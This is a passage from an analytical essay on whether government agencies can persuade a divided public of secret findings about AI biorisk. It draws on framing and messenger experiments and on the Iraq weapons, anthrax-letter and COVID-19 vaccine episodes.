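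Suppose Anna thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the White House has ordered both agencies to confirm the finding whatever the evidence, and her opinion of each agency is otherwise unchanged. The chance of a joint confirmation is then about 86% if the finding is true and about 36% if it is false, mostly because of the possible order. A joint confirmation is therefore 2.4 times as likely if the finding is true, which raises Anna's belief in it to 50% instead of 70%. The security agency alone would also have taken her to 50%, so the health agency's confirmation adds almost nothing for her. It still helps persuade Ben, who would have reached only 33% on the security agency's word alone.

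More signatures would not solve the problem. If there is a one-in-four chance of an order from above, all the agencies will confirm a false finding at least a quarter of the time, however many there are. Full confirmation is therefore at most four times as likely for a true finding as for a false one, and a listener who starts out 30% confident in the finding can never become more than 63% confident. Confirmation from a body that the president does not control could raise her confidence further, because such an order would not bind that body.

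Two agencies can also make the same error even if they answer to different bosses. If both read the same report from the developer and neither tests the model, anything misleading in the report can mislead both. A second agency adds more if it runs its own tests and is free to refuse to sign. The risk for whoever organizes the statement is that the health agency publicly refuses, in which case the statement might not persuade Ben at all.

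The experiments by Hovland and Weiss and by Lupia and McCubbins can't confirm these predictions about joint statements, because students saw one name on each article and players in the coin game heard one adviser. Real listeners might give two agencies from opposite camps more credit than multiplication predicts, because the agreement is surprising. They might also notice only the agency they dislike.

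### Do people think secret information is better?

Secrecy is an obstacle to persuasion because it prevents people from checking the evidence, but it might also impress them. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) ran three experiments on whether people take secrecy as a sign of quality in American foreign policy.

In the first experiment, reported in *How secrecy can distort data* (2013), 97 Americans recruited online played State Department advisers. They read one favorable and one unfavorable fact about each of four foreign politicians and rated from 1 to 5 whether the United States should support him. Some were told that the unfavorable facts were classified and the favorable ones public, and others were told the opposite. Average support was 2.53 when the unfavorable facts were classified and 3.01 when the favorable ones were.

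In the second experiment, 56 students at the University of Colorado read two real policy papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. One came from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. The researchers told each student that one of the papers, chosen at random, had been secret. On an 11-point scale, students rated the quality of papers described as secret at 7.46 on average, compared with 6.93 for those described as public (Richey 2013, *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*).

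For the National Security Council's paper alone, *How secrecy can distort data* gives averages of 8 when students thought it had been secret and 6.89 when they thought it had been public. If about half the students saw each version, the State Department's paper must have averaged about 6.9 when secret and 7.0 when public. Secrecy would then have helped only the National Security Council's paper, which would matter when choosing an agency to vouch for evidence. But this calculation combines two summaries of a small experiment, and Travers and colleagues say the effect applied to both bodies' documents.

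The third experiment used a single National Security Council memo from 1978 about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. According to the researchers' newspaper article, quoted in *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013), participants who thought the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate. They also considered the council's decisions wiser.

These participants may not have made a mistake. In a comment on Richey's post, Dick Heuer objected that a preference for secret information is a bias only if secret information is no better than public information. Nicholas Bohm, commenting on Schneier's post, pointed out that officials may write more frankly when they don't expect the public to read what they write. A memo written for colleagues would then be stronger evidence for its claims than a press release.

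This defense does not apply when an agency withholds its evidence. In all three experiments, participants read the information itself and were merely told that it was or had been secret. With AI biorisk, the evidence stays secret and the agency writes its conclusion for the public. Readers can't judge the evidence, and the conclusion has none of the frankness of a private memo.

In the article that Schneier quotes, Travers and colleagues suggested that the secrecy of the National Security Agency's phone surveillance may itself have led the public to assume that the information was valuable, even though people could not see it. Their experiments did not test this. A commenter on Schneier's post who had read the paper said that the researchers chose obscure subjects on which participants were unlikely to have opinions already. AI and biological weapons may not be obscure enough for the result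 to carry over.

*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) comes closer to the case of a withheld finding. It reports two survey experiments, on nationally representative samples, about unnamed officials who reveal part of a secret. Such messages could raise support for using force, apparently because people inferred that the policy was succeeding. But supporting a military operation is different from believing a scientific result, and people who hear from an anonymous official have no particular agency to distrust.

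*Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* reports a survey experiment in which respondents generally disliked secret talks between governments. They tolerated secrecy more when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less when a government used it to avoid criticism at home. An agency that keeps a weapons plan secret has one of the more acceptable reasons, protecting sensitive information, but it would have to persuade people that this is its real reason.

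Political loyalties can affect that judgment. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines*, reports on research by Victoria Parker and colleagues, who found that claims of censorship on controversial subjects such as vaccine risks divided people along ideological lines. PoliSciData's *Political Knowledge Shapes Attitudes About Presidential Secrecy* summarizes a survey that asked the same people, before and after the 2016 election, how easy it should be for the president to keep documents secret. Their answers depended strongly on the partisan context. Neither study repeated the experiments by Travers and colleagues, so they don't overturn the finding that a "secret" label can make a document seem better. But they make it risky to expect the same benefit when an agency asks people from both parties to accept a conclusion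 about AI biorisk without seeing the evidence.

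## Do national-security frames and military messengers persuade people in experiments?

A message's frame is the kind of problem it says it is about, and its messenger is the person or body that delivers it. Either a general or a health official can call AI biorisk a national-security problem. But security warnings usually come from security officials, so it is easy to mistake the messenger's effect for the frame's, or the reverse.

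Suppose researchers warn a group of Republicans that an AI model gives dangerous help with biological weapons. Half of them read a warning from a general about national security, and 50% of those readers believe it. The other half read a warning from a CDC official about public health, and 40% believe it. At least three explanations fit this result equally well.

| What people read | If only the messenger matters | If only the frame matters | If the general persuades people only about security |
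|---|---|---|---|
| Security frame, general (tested) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Health frame, CDC official (tested) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Security frame, CDC official (not tested) | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Health frame, general (not tested) | 50% | 40% | 40% |

The explanations predict different results only for the two groups that the researchers left out. If only the frame matters, a civilian testing center could gain ten points by describing its work as national security. Under either of the other explanations, it would gain nothing unless the general delivered the message.

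Climate change is the best-studied comparison. Like AI biorisk, it involves scientific claims that most people can't check for themselves, and researchers have presented it as a threat to both health and security.

### Changing the frame

An early experiment in December 2010 gave a national sample of 1,127 Americans one of three news articles, which presented climate change as a threat to the environment, public health or national security. Participants clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful or angry. The researchers sorted participants into six groups, from people alarmed about climate change to people who dismissed it. The experiment led to later work on messengers by Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*.

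Overall, the health article produced the most hope and the least anger, and the security article did the opposite. The people angriest about the security article were those who doubted or dismissed climate change. They made up 31% of the sample and leaned conservative, so one might have expected a security frame to persuade them.

However, readers' hope or anger doesn't show whether they believed what they read. In the health article, 57% of readers felt hopeful about a sentence on redesigning cities for walking, cycling and public transport, but they may only have liked the idea. The security article also combined the security frame with a military messenger. One of the two sentences that most angered the doubters cited a Pentagon review that listed global warming as a security issue. They may have resented the argument, the Pentagon's involvement or the researchers' attempt to link a cause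 they cared about with one they rejected.

*Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (McCright, Charters and colleagues, 2016) measured beliefs directly. In early 2014, the researchers gave 1,591 people, recruited online, an invented news article about calls to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Some versions added about 300 words arguing for the reductions on grounds of national security, public health, the economy or Christian stewardship of the earth. About half the participants also read 142 words of common arguments against climate science.

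The security arguments worked in the narrow sense that people who read them rated the effect of emissions policies on national security one point higher, on a seven-point scale, than people who read the plain article. When the opposing arguments followed, the increase was 0.66 points. The health arguments raised ratings of the effect on public health by 0.36 points. With the opposing arguments added, that increase was 0.21 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

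Neither frame significantly increased belief that climate change was real, acceptance of climate science or support for reducing emissions, although people accepted that cutting emissions would help national security. Someone might similarly agree that a biological weapon would threaten national security but still doubt that a chatbot helps anyone make one.

The short passage of opposing arguments affected these general beliefs more than any of the longer frames did. According to the published estimates, it lowered belief in climate change by about 0.6 points among the most conservative participants and had almost no effect on the most liberal. This is a serious problem for an agency that keeps its evidence secret, because it can't publish that evidence to answer a critic.

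Gainous and Merry (2022) compared three kinds of national-security frame in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue* and found that one about energy dependence had the strongest effect.

McCright and colleagues describe an experiment by Lockwood (2011) in which an energy-security frame increased support for renewable energy but not for energy-efficiency rules or climate aid to developing countries. A person can want more wind farms to reduce oil imports without accepting any claim about the climate, so support for a policy may rise while belief in the scientific finding behind it stays the same.

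Pooled results for health frames are not encouraging either. *Message Framing and Climate Change Communication* (Li and Su, 2018) combined 26 comparisons from ten studies. Environmental, economic and moral frames had small to medium effects on people's willingness to act and support for climate policy, while health frames had almost none. Evidently, the hopeful reactions found in 2010 do not guarantee persuasion.

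### When framing backfires

Singh and Swanson (2017), in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, tested a security frame with and without a named source. In March 2015, two groups of about 150 people each read the same paragraph about the dangers of climate change to the armed forces and global stability, but only one group saw the Department of Defense named as the source. Other groups read paragraphs from the United Nations refugee agency or the National Academy of Sciences, with or without the source named. A control group of 157 read nothing.

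None of the frames changed the average rating of how important climate policy was. But some led Republicans and people on the right to rate it lower, while Democrats and people on the left sometimes rated it higher. These patterns tended to be strongest when participants saw the source. Official names seem to have widened the disagreement between the parties, though the party groups were small and the effect did not appear with every frame.

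Believing a claim is also different from rating a policy as important. A Republican might believe the Defense Department about rising seas and still rank terrorism higher. The department answered to President Obama in 2015, so some Republicans may have been reacting to his administration. Singh and Swanson did not vary the president's name, but Burnitt and colleagues later did in their experiment on citrus spraying.

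*Speaking through security or health* (2021), a student experiment, compared a national-security frame, a health frame and a control condition among 1,115 people. Republicans who saw either frame supported climate policy less, and saw less risk, than Republicans in the control condition. The student had inferred that a security frame should work well on Republicans because they have more confidence in the military than Democrats do. Readers of Gallup's and Pew's polls might also make that inference.

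A single student project is weak evidence that security frames usually backfire. It is more useful as a warning against predicting persuasion from polls, because people who trust the military may not be persuaded by every argument that mentions national security.

### Generals, scientists and party leaders

Bolsen and colleagues varied the messenger more widely. In July 2018 they recruited 1,850 people online and gave each a short appeal for energy efficiency and renewable energy. Half the appeals described climate change as a threat to national security, through migration and possible war over land or water. The rest described it as a threat to the environment, through floods, droughts and wildfires. Participants read that the appeal came from military leaders, climate scientists, Republican leaders in Congress, Democratic leaders in Congress or "some groups". About 185 people read each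 of the ten versions.

Among all participants, attributing the appeal to military leaders increased the belief that climate change threatened national security, whichever frame the appeal used. Attributing the security appeal to them did not increase belief that climate change was happening or that scientists agreed about it, or support for renewable energy. People seem to have accepted the military's judgment on security but not on climate science.

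A general who vouched for an AI biorisk finding could face the same limit. Listeners might believe him when he says terrorists want biological weapons, but not when he says a model's advice on growing a virus would work.

The table compares the frames among Republicans alone, using their average rating of climate change as a threat to national security, from 1 (none at all) to 5 (a great deal). The averages are calculated from the effects that Bolsen and colleagues report.

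| Who made the appeal | Security frame | Environmental frame |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed groups | 2.09 | 2.48 |
| Military leaders | 2.56 | 2.61 |
| Climate scientists | 2.21 | 2.57 |
| Republican leaders | 2.31 | 2.66 |
| Democratic leaders | 2.28 | 2.27 |

When the appeal came from unnamed groups, Republicans who read about national security saw less of a security threat (2.09) than those who read about the environment (2.48). About 56 Republicans read each version, so this difference could be due to chance. When the security appeal came from military leaders, its figure rose to 2.56, close to the figures for the environmental appeal. The table contains no evidence that the security frame persuades Republicans by itself.

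Messengers may persuade people only when the frame suits them. Republicans also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that human-caused climate change was a hoax. Military leaders lowered agreement from 4.07 to 3.46 when they spoke about security, but raised it from 3.52 to 4.06 when they spoke about the environment. This resembles the last column of the first table, where the general persuades people only about security.

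A similar problem arose when scientists spoke about security. People who read the security appeal from climate scientists were less sure that climate change was happening and that scientists agreed about it than people who read the appeal from unnamed groups. But when scientists made the environmental appeal, Republicans' belief in scientific agreement rose by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. If that pattern is real, a scientific body that adopts the language of national security could lose some credibility on science.

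The results by party deserve caution, however. Bolsen and colleagues made 112 comparisons between a named messenger and unnamed groups, 56 for each party, and marked 24 as statistically significant. They used a lenient threshold that chance alone would cross about one time in ten in each direction, which would produce about 22 marked results in total. The comparisons overlap, so this count does not prove that the messengers had no effect. The researchers also predicted that military leaders would strengthen the security appeal, which makes that result more credible than a pattern picked out afterwards.

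Appeals from party leaders produced some of the larger changes. When Republican leaders made the environmental appeal, Republicans' belief in scientific agreement rose by 0.60 points, and their rating of the environmental threat rose by 0.50 on the five-point scale. When Democratic leaders made the same appeal, Republicans' agreement that climate change was a hoax rose by 0.60.

Bolsen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in which a message from Republican senators made Republicans more likely to accept that humans cause climate change. In both cases, the leaders spoke against their party's expected position, so a listener following Bayes' rule would give their words extra weight.

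### A soldier and a scientist

*A call to arms for climate change* (Motta, Ralston and Spindel, 2021) used something close to the full four-group design. In May 2019, 1,702 American adults read an invented opinion article for at least 20 seconds. The author was either a soldier with ten years in the Army, writing in *Military Times*, or a climate scientist writing in *Scientific American*. The article discussed either the environmental or the national-security consequences of climate change. A fifth group read about the history of baseball.

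Motta and colleagues emphasized the soldier's article about national security. They estimated that 38% of the strongest conservatives who read it believed human activity was causing climate change, compared with 16% of those who read about baseball. They concluded that a trusted messenger and a security frame could together persuade skeptics.

However, the baseball article contained no information about the climate, so the 22-point difference combines the effects of the soldier, the security frame and reading any article about climate change. Readers can use the published estimates to calculate results for the strongest conservatives in the other groups.

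| What the strongest conservatives read | Believed humans cause climate change | Thought it very or extremely dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 16% | 19% |
| Soldier on security | 38% | 31% |
| Scientist on security | 37% | 27% |
| Soldier on the environment | 31% | 19% |
| Scientist on the environment | 32% | 23% |

Replacing the scientist with the soldier changed the result on the factual question by about one point, while replacing the environmental frame with the security frame changed it by five to seven points. All four groups that read a climate article were at least 15 points above the baseball group, so most of the apparent effect came from reading about the subject at all.

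The soldier persuaded these conservatives that climate change was dangerous somewhat better than the scientist did when both wrote about security, and somewhat worse when both wrote about the environment. Like the hoax answers from Bolsen's experiment, this suggests that messenger and frame should match, but the differences among the four articles are small enough to be chance. If the soldier were much more persuasive regardless of frame, the difference should have been easier to see.

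None of the articles changed conservatives' support for four climate policies, such as tougher fuel standards, possibly because the articles didn't argue for any specific policy. There was no clear backlash among liberals. An estimated 93% of the strongest liberals believed in human-caused climate change after reading about baseball, compared with 90% after reading the article in which the soldier discussed security, a difference that chance could easily explain.

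Motta and colleagues acknowledged that a survey experiment may exaggerate a message's effect. Participants answered questions immediately after reading, while people outside an experiment forget what they read and hear opposing arguments. McCright and colleagues' results show how much those arguments could matter.

The researchers chose an ordinary soldier partly because people might suspect a senior officer of political ambition. Gallup later found that Democrats have more confidence in veterans than in the military, which is consistent with that concern. But a government attester would probably speak through a department or a senior official rather than an ordinary soldier.

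### From climate to disease and AI

Singh and Swanson cite research by Kamradt-Scott and McInnes, which found that when health practitioners and elected officials presented influenza as a security threat, the outbreak received more political attention and policy changed. This suggests that a security frame can influence governments, but it does not show that the public became more willing to believe a claim about the disease, since an official may fund preparations for a danger he considers unlikely.

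The climate experiments may underestimate how much a messenger could change opinions about AI biorisk. By 2018, most Americans had heard years of partisan argument about climate change. In Bolsen's experiment, Democrats' average belief that climate change was happening was already above 6.4 on a seven-point scale when unnamed groups made the appeal, which left little room for it to rise. Opinions about whether a chatbot can help someone grow a virus have had much less time to settle, so a credible messenger could influence them more. The messenger should also matter more when the evidence is withheld, since participants in the climate experiments had arguments to weigh as well as a name.

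Most of the climate messages also asked readers to support action or at least to be concerned, and some Republicans may have rejected them because they disliked the policies. An attester, by contrast, could report that a model improved people's weapons plans without proposing any regulation. That might provoke less resistance, although people who oppose regulation could still see the finding as a step toward it.

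These are reasons to expect different results for AI, but they do not favor the security frame in particular. McCright and colleagues found that people could accept a security argument without changing their beliefs about the underlying science. That result does not depend on climate change being an old partisan issue, because agreeing that a danger would matter to the armed forces is no reason to think the danger is real, whether it comes from rising seas or an AI model.

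The results for military messengers are more likely to be out of date. The Reagan Institute's surveys show that both parties had much more confidence in the military in 2018 than they do now.

In Bolsen's experiment, military leaders raised Democrats' rating of the national-security threat by 0.28 points with the security frame and 0.57 with the environmental frame. They raised Republicans' rating by 0.47 points with the security frame and 0.13 with the environmental frame. Military leaders therefore seem to have been about as persuasive to Democrats as to Republicans in 2018. Democrats' confidence in the military is now about half what it was, so the same appeal could lose much of its effect on them. It might also have less effect on Republicans.

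## What happened when agencies vouched for biological claims the public could not check?

Outside experiments, it may be years before anyone can check an agency's claims. Since 2001, American agencies have asked the public to trust them about Iraq's biological weapons, the anthrax letters, the first COVID-19 vaccines and the origin of the pandemic.

### Iraq's mobile laboratories

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. Their analysts, who in the late 1990s had thought that Iraq could have biological weapons, now concluded that it did. An important reason was a set of reports that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile factories. Most of these reports came from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence was questioning.

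Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003. Powell, a retired general, had once been the country's top military officer. Shortly before the speech, Gallup found that 63% of Americans trusted him more than President George W. Bush to make decisions about Iraq, while 24% trusted Bush more.

Powell told the Council about an eyewitness to an accident that killed 12 technicians. He said three other sources supported the account: a civil engineer, someone else "in a position to know" and an Iraqi major who had defected. Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* reproduces the passage. The public did not learn the informants' names or see records of their interviews.

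People who thought the four sources were independent had good reason to find them persuasive. Suppose a listener began 30% confident in the claim and thought each source was twice as likely to tell this story if it was true as if it was false. Four independent sources would raise her confidence to 87%, but one would raise it only to 46%. Powell's listeners had no way to know that the agencies' case relied mainly on Curveball, or that the Defense Intelligence Agency had already warned in May 2002 that the major was a fabricator.

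Powell also showed drawings of the mobile laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* describes a brief reference in a later official report to a working replica that government contractors had supposedly built. Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control expert at the University of Maryland, looked into this and concluded that nobody had built one. He believed the government had only ever prepared the drawings.

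Gallup asked about several of the administration's claims just before the speech and again just after it. The table's figures are from Moore (2003), *Public Rallying Around Bush's Call for War*.

| Claim | Certain it was true, before | Certain, after | Certain or thought it likely, before | Certain or thought it likely, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq has biological or chemical weapons | 50% | 56% | 94% | 94% |
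| Iraq has facilities to create weapons of mass destruction | 46% | 55% | 95% | 93% |
| Iraq has ties to al-Qaeda | 39% | 39% | 87% | 86% |

Almost everyone already thought the weapons existed, so Powell could do little except make people more certain. Gallup asked the earlier question of half its sample, so the six-point rise in certainty about biological or chemical weapons is barely larger than chance could produce. Powell also argued that Iraq had links with al-Qaeda, but certainty about that did not increase.

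The *Los Angeles Times* tried to isolate the speech's effect by calling back 809 people it had interviewed shortly before. The share who trusted Bush to make the right decision about Iraq rose from 53% to 57%, and seven in ten of those who watched Powell said he had proved that Iraq had the weapons. Because the same people were polled both times, the rise did not come from a change in who answered. But *Americans Convinced by Powell U.N. Address Even If Member Nations Are Not* points out that the government had also raised its terrorism alert between the two rounds. The alert may have affected the answers.

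Support for an invasion rose from 58% to 63% after the speech and had slipped back to 59% by late February, according to Gallup.

The parties disagreed about whether the administration had made the case for military action. In a CBS News poll taken on the day of the speech and the day after, reported in *U.S. Has Made Case Against Iraq*, 72% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said it had. About two-thirds of each party had seen or heard something about the speech, so attention to it does not explain the difference.

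Many Democrats evidently opposed the war even though they believed Iraq had the weapons, so disbelief does not explain their opposition either. In Gallup's poll that week, 94% of adults thought it at least likely that Iraq had biological or chemical weapons. If Democrats made up a third of adults and the other 6% were all Democrats, more than 80% of Democrats would still have thought the weapons likely. A pollster who asked only about the war would have badly underestimated how many Democrats believed the agencies.

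The public also heard a more confident claim than the analysts had made. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the agencies' unclassified version of the estimate left out phrases such as "we judge", which marked conclusions as opinions.

American troops found no biological weapons after the invasion. On 27 May 2003, a secret American team reported to Washington that two captured trailers had nothing to do with biological weapons, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarized in *US Team Concluded Trailers in Iraq Not Mobile Weapons Labs* (2006). Two days later, Bush said the trailers were the mobile laboratories, and the public heard his claim without the team's finding. In a Harris poll that June, 69% of Americans said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the war began, and 56% thought the government had tried to present the information accurately, according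 to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *With 20-Year Hindsight, Public Opinion and the Iraq War*.

In March 2005, an official commission found that Curveball had made up his story and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not tried to verify it. Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, a federal judge appointed by Ronald Reagan, led the commission. Analysts had noticed warning signs before the 2002 estimate but discounted them. The commission told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all of [their] pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons, according to the Arms Control Association.

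By then the parties were arguing about whether Bush had misled the country, and the commission could not settle that question. SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* quotes the commission's members as saying that they had no authority to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence.

Belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction lasted much longer among Republicans than among Democrats. Most people in both parties accepted the claim in 2003, and the government later withdrew it. In a 2012 YouGov survey for the political scientist Benjamin Valentino, about six in ten Republicans still said that Iraq had such weapons when the United States invaded, compared with fewer than one in six Democrats. Some Republicans may have been thinking of the old chemical shells that troops did find.

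Most adults viewed the CIA favorably in Pew's 2018 poll, so the failure did not give the agency a lasting bad reputation. The poll came too late to show whether trust had dropped in 2005 and recovered, or had never dropped much.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two Democratic senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Health officials had to tell the public who was in danger before anyone knew who had sent the letters.

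Early on, officials wrongly thought that workers at the Brentwood postal center in Washington, which had sorted the anthrax letters, were not at risk. Senate staff were treated quickly, but the postal workers waited nearly a week longer. Four of them developed the most lethal form of the disease and two died, according to HealthDay's *Anthrax Attacks Left a Lingering Mistrust*. Researchers who held discussions with 36 Brentwood employees about a year later found that they still distrusted the officials, whose reassurance they had relied on without being able to check it. Their distrust had no obvious connection to party.

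National results were better for the health agencies. *Public Response to the Anthrax Threats* (Blendon, Benson and colleagues, 2001) reported a Harvard survey from the last week of October. In it, 48% said they would trust the CDC's director a great deal or quite a lot for reliable information during a national outbreak caused by bioterrorism, compared with 33% for both the FBI's director and the head of Homeland Security. Sixty percent thought the CDC was presenting the size of the anthrax threat accurately, while 17% thought it was understating the threat and 14% thought it was overstating it.

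This poll is one of the few to ask about both security and health officials in a biological emergency. It shows that a bioweapon attack did not automatically make people turn to security agencies. However, Blendon and colleagues gave no results by party, and they asked about information on an outbreak. People might prefer a doctor's advice on antibiotics but an FBI agent's opinion on who sent the letters.

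In late November, Gallup found that 48% of Americans thought non-citizens were behind most of the anthrax cases, while 40% blamed US citizens. The FBI had already published a profile describing the likely sender as a lone adult man, and officials had said they were leaning towards a domestic culprit. Many people had either not heard this or not accepted it.

The investigation lasted seven years and for a long time focused on Steven Hatfill, a scientist who turned out to be innocent. In June 2008 the Justice Department agreed to pay him $5.82 million, Democracy Now! reported. In August 2008 the FBI announced that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's biodefense laboratory, had carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had died from an overdose a few days earlier, so no defense lawyer would cross-examine the FBI's witnesses, and they were under less pressure to tell the truth.

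The FBI's scientists had found four distinctive mutations in the anthrax from the letters. Of more than 1,000 samples they collected from laboratories, eight had all four mutations, and the FBI traced these to a flask in Ivins's care. But about 100 scientists had access to the eight samples or some connection with them, according to CIDRAP News' *FBI says it easily replicated anthrax used in attacks* (2008). Even a perfect genetic match would have identified only a flask, so the FBI had to use ordinary detective work to identify a person.

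The FBI did not publish a detailed report on the DNA evidence at the time, and politicians from both parties objected. Arlen Specter, the leading Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, called the case "very much an open matter". Democratic leaders of the House Judiciary Committee wrote to the FBI's director about "important and lingering questions". Emptywheel's *Anthrax* (2008) quotes both statements from a *New York Times* article. The reporters had interviewed two dozen experts, investigators and members of Congress with doubts about the case.

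At a news conference that August, the FBI admitted that it had destroyed an early sample from Ivins because he had prepared it incorrectly. Vahid Majidi, who ran the FBI's weapons of mass destruction directorate, said "There's always going to be a spore on a grassy knoll," because he did not expect to convince everyone.

The next month the FBI announced that it would ask the National Academy of Sciences for an independent review. The academy's research arm received about 9,000 pages of material that the public could not see, and the FBI gave some of its briefings in closed sessions. This gave the reviewers a role close to vouching for the evidence, and they were free to disagree with the FBI, which had hired them.

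The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the genetic results were consistent with the anthrax having come from Ivins's flask but did not prove it. It found the link weaker than the Justice Department had stated. Some of the same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture. The reviewers confirmed other claims, including that nobody had genetically engineered the anthrax.

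But the FBI decided which science the reviewers would examine, and it gave them another 641 pages only at the end of the study. Those pages included limited information about tests at an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly had an anthrax program. The reviewers wanted someone to examine that evidence more thoroughly, with the classified documents. They also found it hard to establish the FBI's scientific conclusions, because FBI officials had not given them the conclusions in writing and the officials' presentations differed from what the Justice Department told the public.

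The reviewers had agreed not to give an opinion on Ivins's guilt. The government thanked them in the Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches* and repeated that Ivins was the culprit, saying that the whole investigation, not the science alone, had identified him. Both positions can be correct. But someone who wanted to know whether the FBI had caught the right man learned only that one part of its case was weaker than the FBI had claimed.

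The Harvard and Gallup polls were taken years before the FBI named Ivins, so they can't show whether Republicans and Democrats accepted its conclusion. The best evidence is the reaction in Congress, where the doubters came from both parties. Neither party had much to gain from Ivins's guilt or innocence, so scientific and procedural objections may have mattered more to the doubters.

### Vaccines before the 2020 election

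The vaccine case differs from the others because the FDA eventually published much of its evidence. But in the summer and autumn of 2020, the trials were unfinished, and people had to decide whether they would trust an approval the FDA had not yet given.

Americans had some reason to worry about political pressure on the FDA in 2020. In March the agency allowed emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted for COVID-19, and it withdrew the authorization in June. In August, a day after Trump accused the "deep state" at the FDA of delaying vaccines and treatments, the agency authorized blood plasma from recovered patients. Stephen Hahn, who led the FDA, greatly overstated how many lives the plasma would save and apologized the next day. In September, 62% of adults told KFF they were worried that pressure from the Trump administration would lead the FDA to rush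 a vaccine, including 85% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans.

Pew asked people several times whether they would definitely or probably get a COVID-19 vaccine. The last row also counts people who had already received a dose.

| Pew survey | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 79% | 65% | +14 | 72% |
| September 2020 | 58% | 44% | +14 | 51% |
| November 2020 | 69% | 50% | +19 | 60% |
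| February 2021 | 83% | 56% | +27 | 69% |

Pew found that willingness fell by 21 points in both parties by September, although KFF's results would suggest a larger drop among Democrats. Democrats may have been worried about Trump while Republicans lost interest for other reasons, such as thinking the virus less dangerous. Pew's figures can't show whether this is what happened, but they do show that a large partisan gap in distrust of an approval process doesn't always produce an equally large gap in what people plan to do.

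By the time of Pew's November survey, the FDA had published stricter safety guidance, Biden had won the election and two companies had announced strong trial results. Any of these could have helped willingness to be vaccinated recover. On 10 December the FDA's outside advisers discussed the first vaccine's trial data at a public meeting and voted 17 to 4 in favor, with one abstention. The agency authorized the vaccine the next day. Newspapers reported that the White House chief of staff had told FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn to authorize it by that evening or resign, though Hahn disputed this account.

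Few people could judge a vaccine trial for themselves, but anyone who distrusted Hahn could find out what independent scientists thought of the same data. Neither party turned against the FDA's decision between November and February. Willingness to be vaccinated rose 14 points among Democrats, whose candidate had just won the presidency, and 6 points among Republicans.

*Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination* (Kreps, Prasad and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that separated the agency's endorsement from the president's. On 9 July 2020, 1,971 American adults recruited online each saw five pairs of imaginary vaccines. The researchers randomly varied how well each vaccine worked, its side effects, how long its protection lasted, the country that developed it, the type of FDA authorization and who recommended it. Participants chose one vaccine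 or neither from each pair, and said how likely they were to take each one.

| Who recommended the vaccine | Change in the chance of choosing it, compared with Trump | Would be at least slightly likely to take it |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | – | 52% |
| Joe Biden | +2 points | 55% |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | +6 points | 58% |
| CDC | +9 points | 59% |

The CDC's recommendation had a slightly larger effect than raising the vaccine's effectiveness from 50% to 70%, which added 7 points. Biden's recommendation did not have a statistically significant advantage over Trump's. Full FDA approval added 3 points more than an emergency authorization. Participants also saw the vaccine's effectiveness and side effects, so the recommendation mattered even when they had other information.

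Every vaccine in the experiment had an endorser, so the results can't show whether the CDC attracted people or Trump put them off. Brookings' *Will Americans trust a COVID-19 vaccine?*, an article by members of the research team, advised politicians to "keep mum" on the grounds that political involvement reduced support for vaccination. The results support choosing the CDC over Trump or Biden as an endorser, but they don't show that a politician's endorsement is worse than none.

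The published article doesn't report the endorsements' effects by party, and these may have differed widely even though the average was the same. About 47% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 43% were Republicans or leaned Republican. If the CDC's name had added 20 points among Democrats, subtracted 3 among Republicans and added 9 among everyone else, the average effect would still have been 9 points.

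A later experiment suggests that at least some Republicans preferred Trump. The researchers showed 387 unvaccinated Trump voters a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine, a video of a public health expert presenting facts, or neither. Trump's video raised by about 85% the odds that people intended to get vaccinated rather than refuse. The expert's video had no detectable effect. The estimate for Trump's video is very uncertain, plausibly ranging from almost no effect to more than tripling the odds, and the two speakers also said different things. But the result fits the prediction that people give extra weight to an endorsement from someone they consider to be on their side.

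By spring 2021, only 37% of Americans had a lot of trust in the FDA, according to a Harvard survey reported by WRVO (2021). "If we substituted the FBI for the CDC," said Robert Blendon, who had also run the 2001 anthrax survey, "it would not do a lot better." This was his judgment about distrust of government in general, and the survey did not test it.

Another Harvard survey found that people with little trust in the health agencies mainly thought that politics or corporations had influenced the agencies' recommendations, or that the recommendations conflicted. People with high trust credited the agencies more for giving clear advice based on science than for controlling the virus, according to SSRS's *Trust in US Public Health Agencies During COVID-19*. This is some evidence that people care about how an agency reaches a conclusion as well as how events turn out, though the reasons they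 gave may just justify an opinion they already held.

### The agencies disagree about where COVID-19 began

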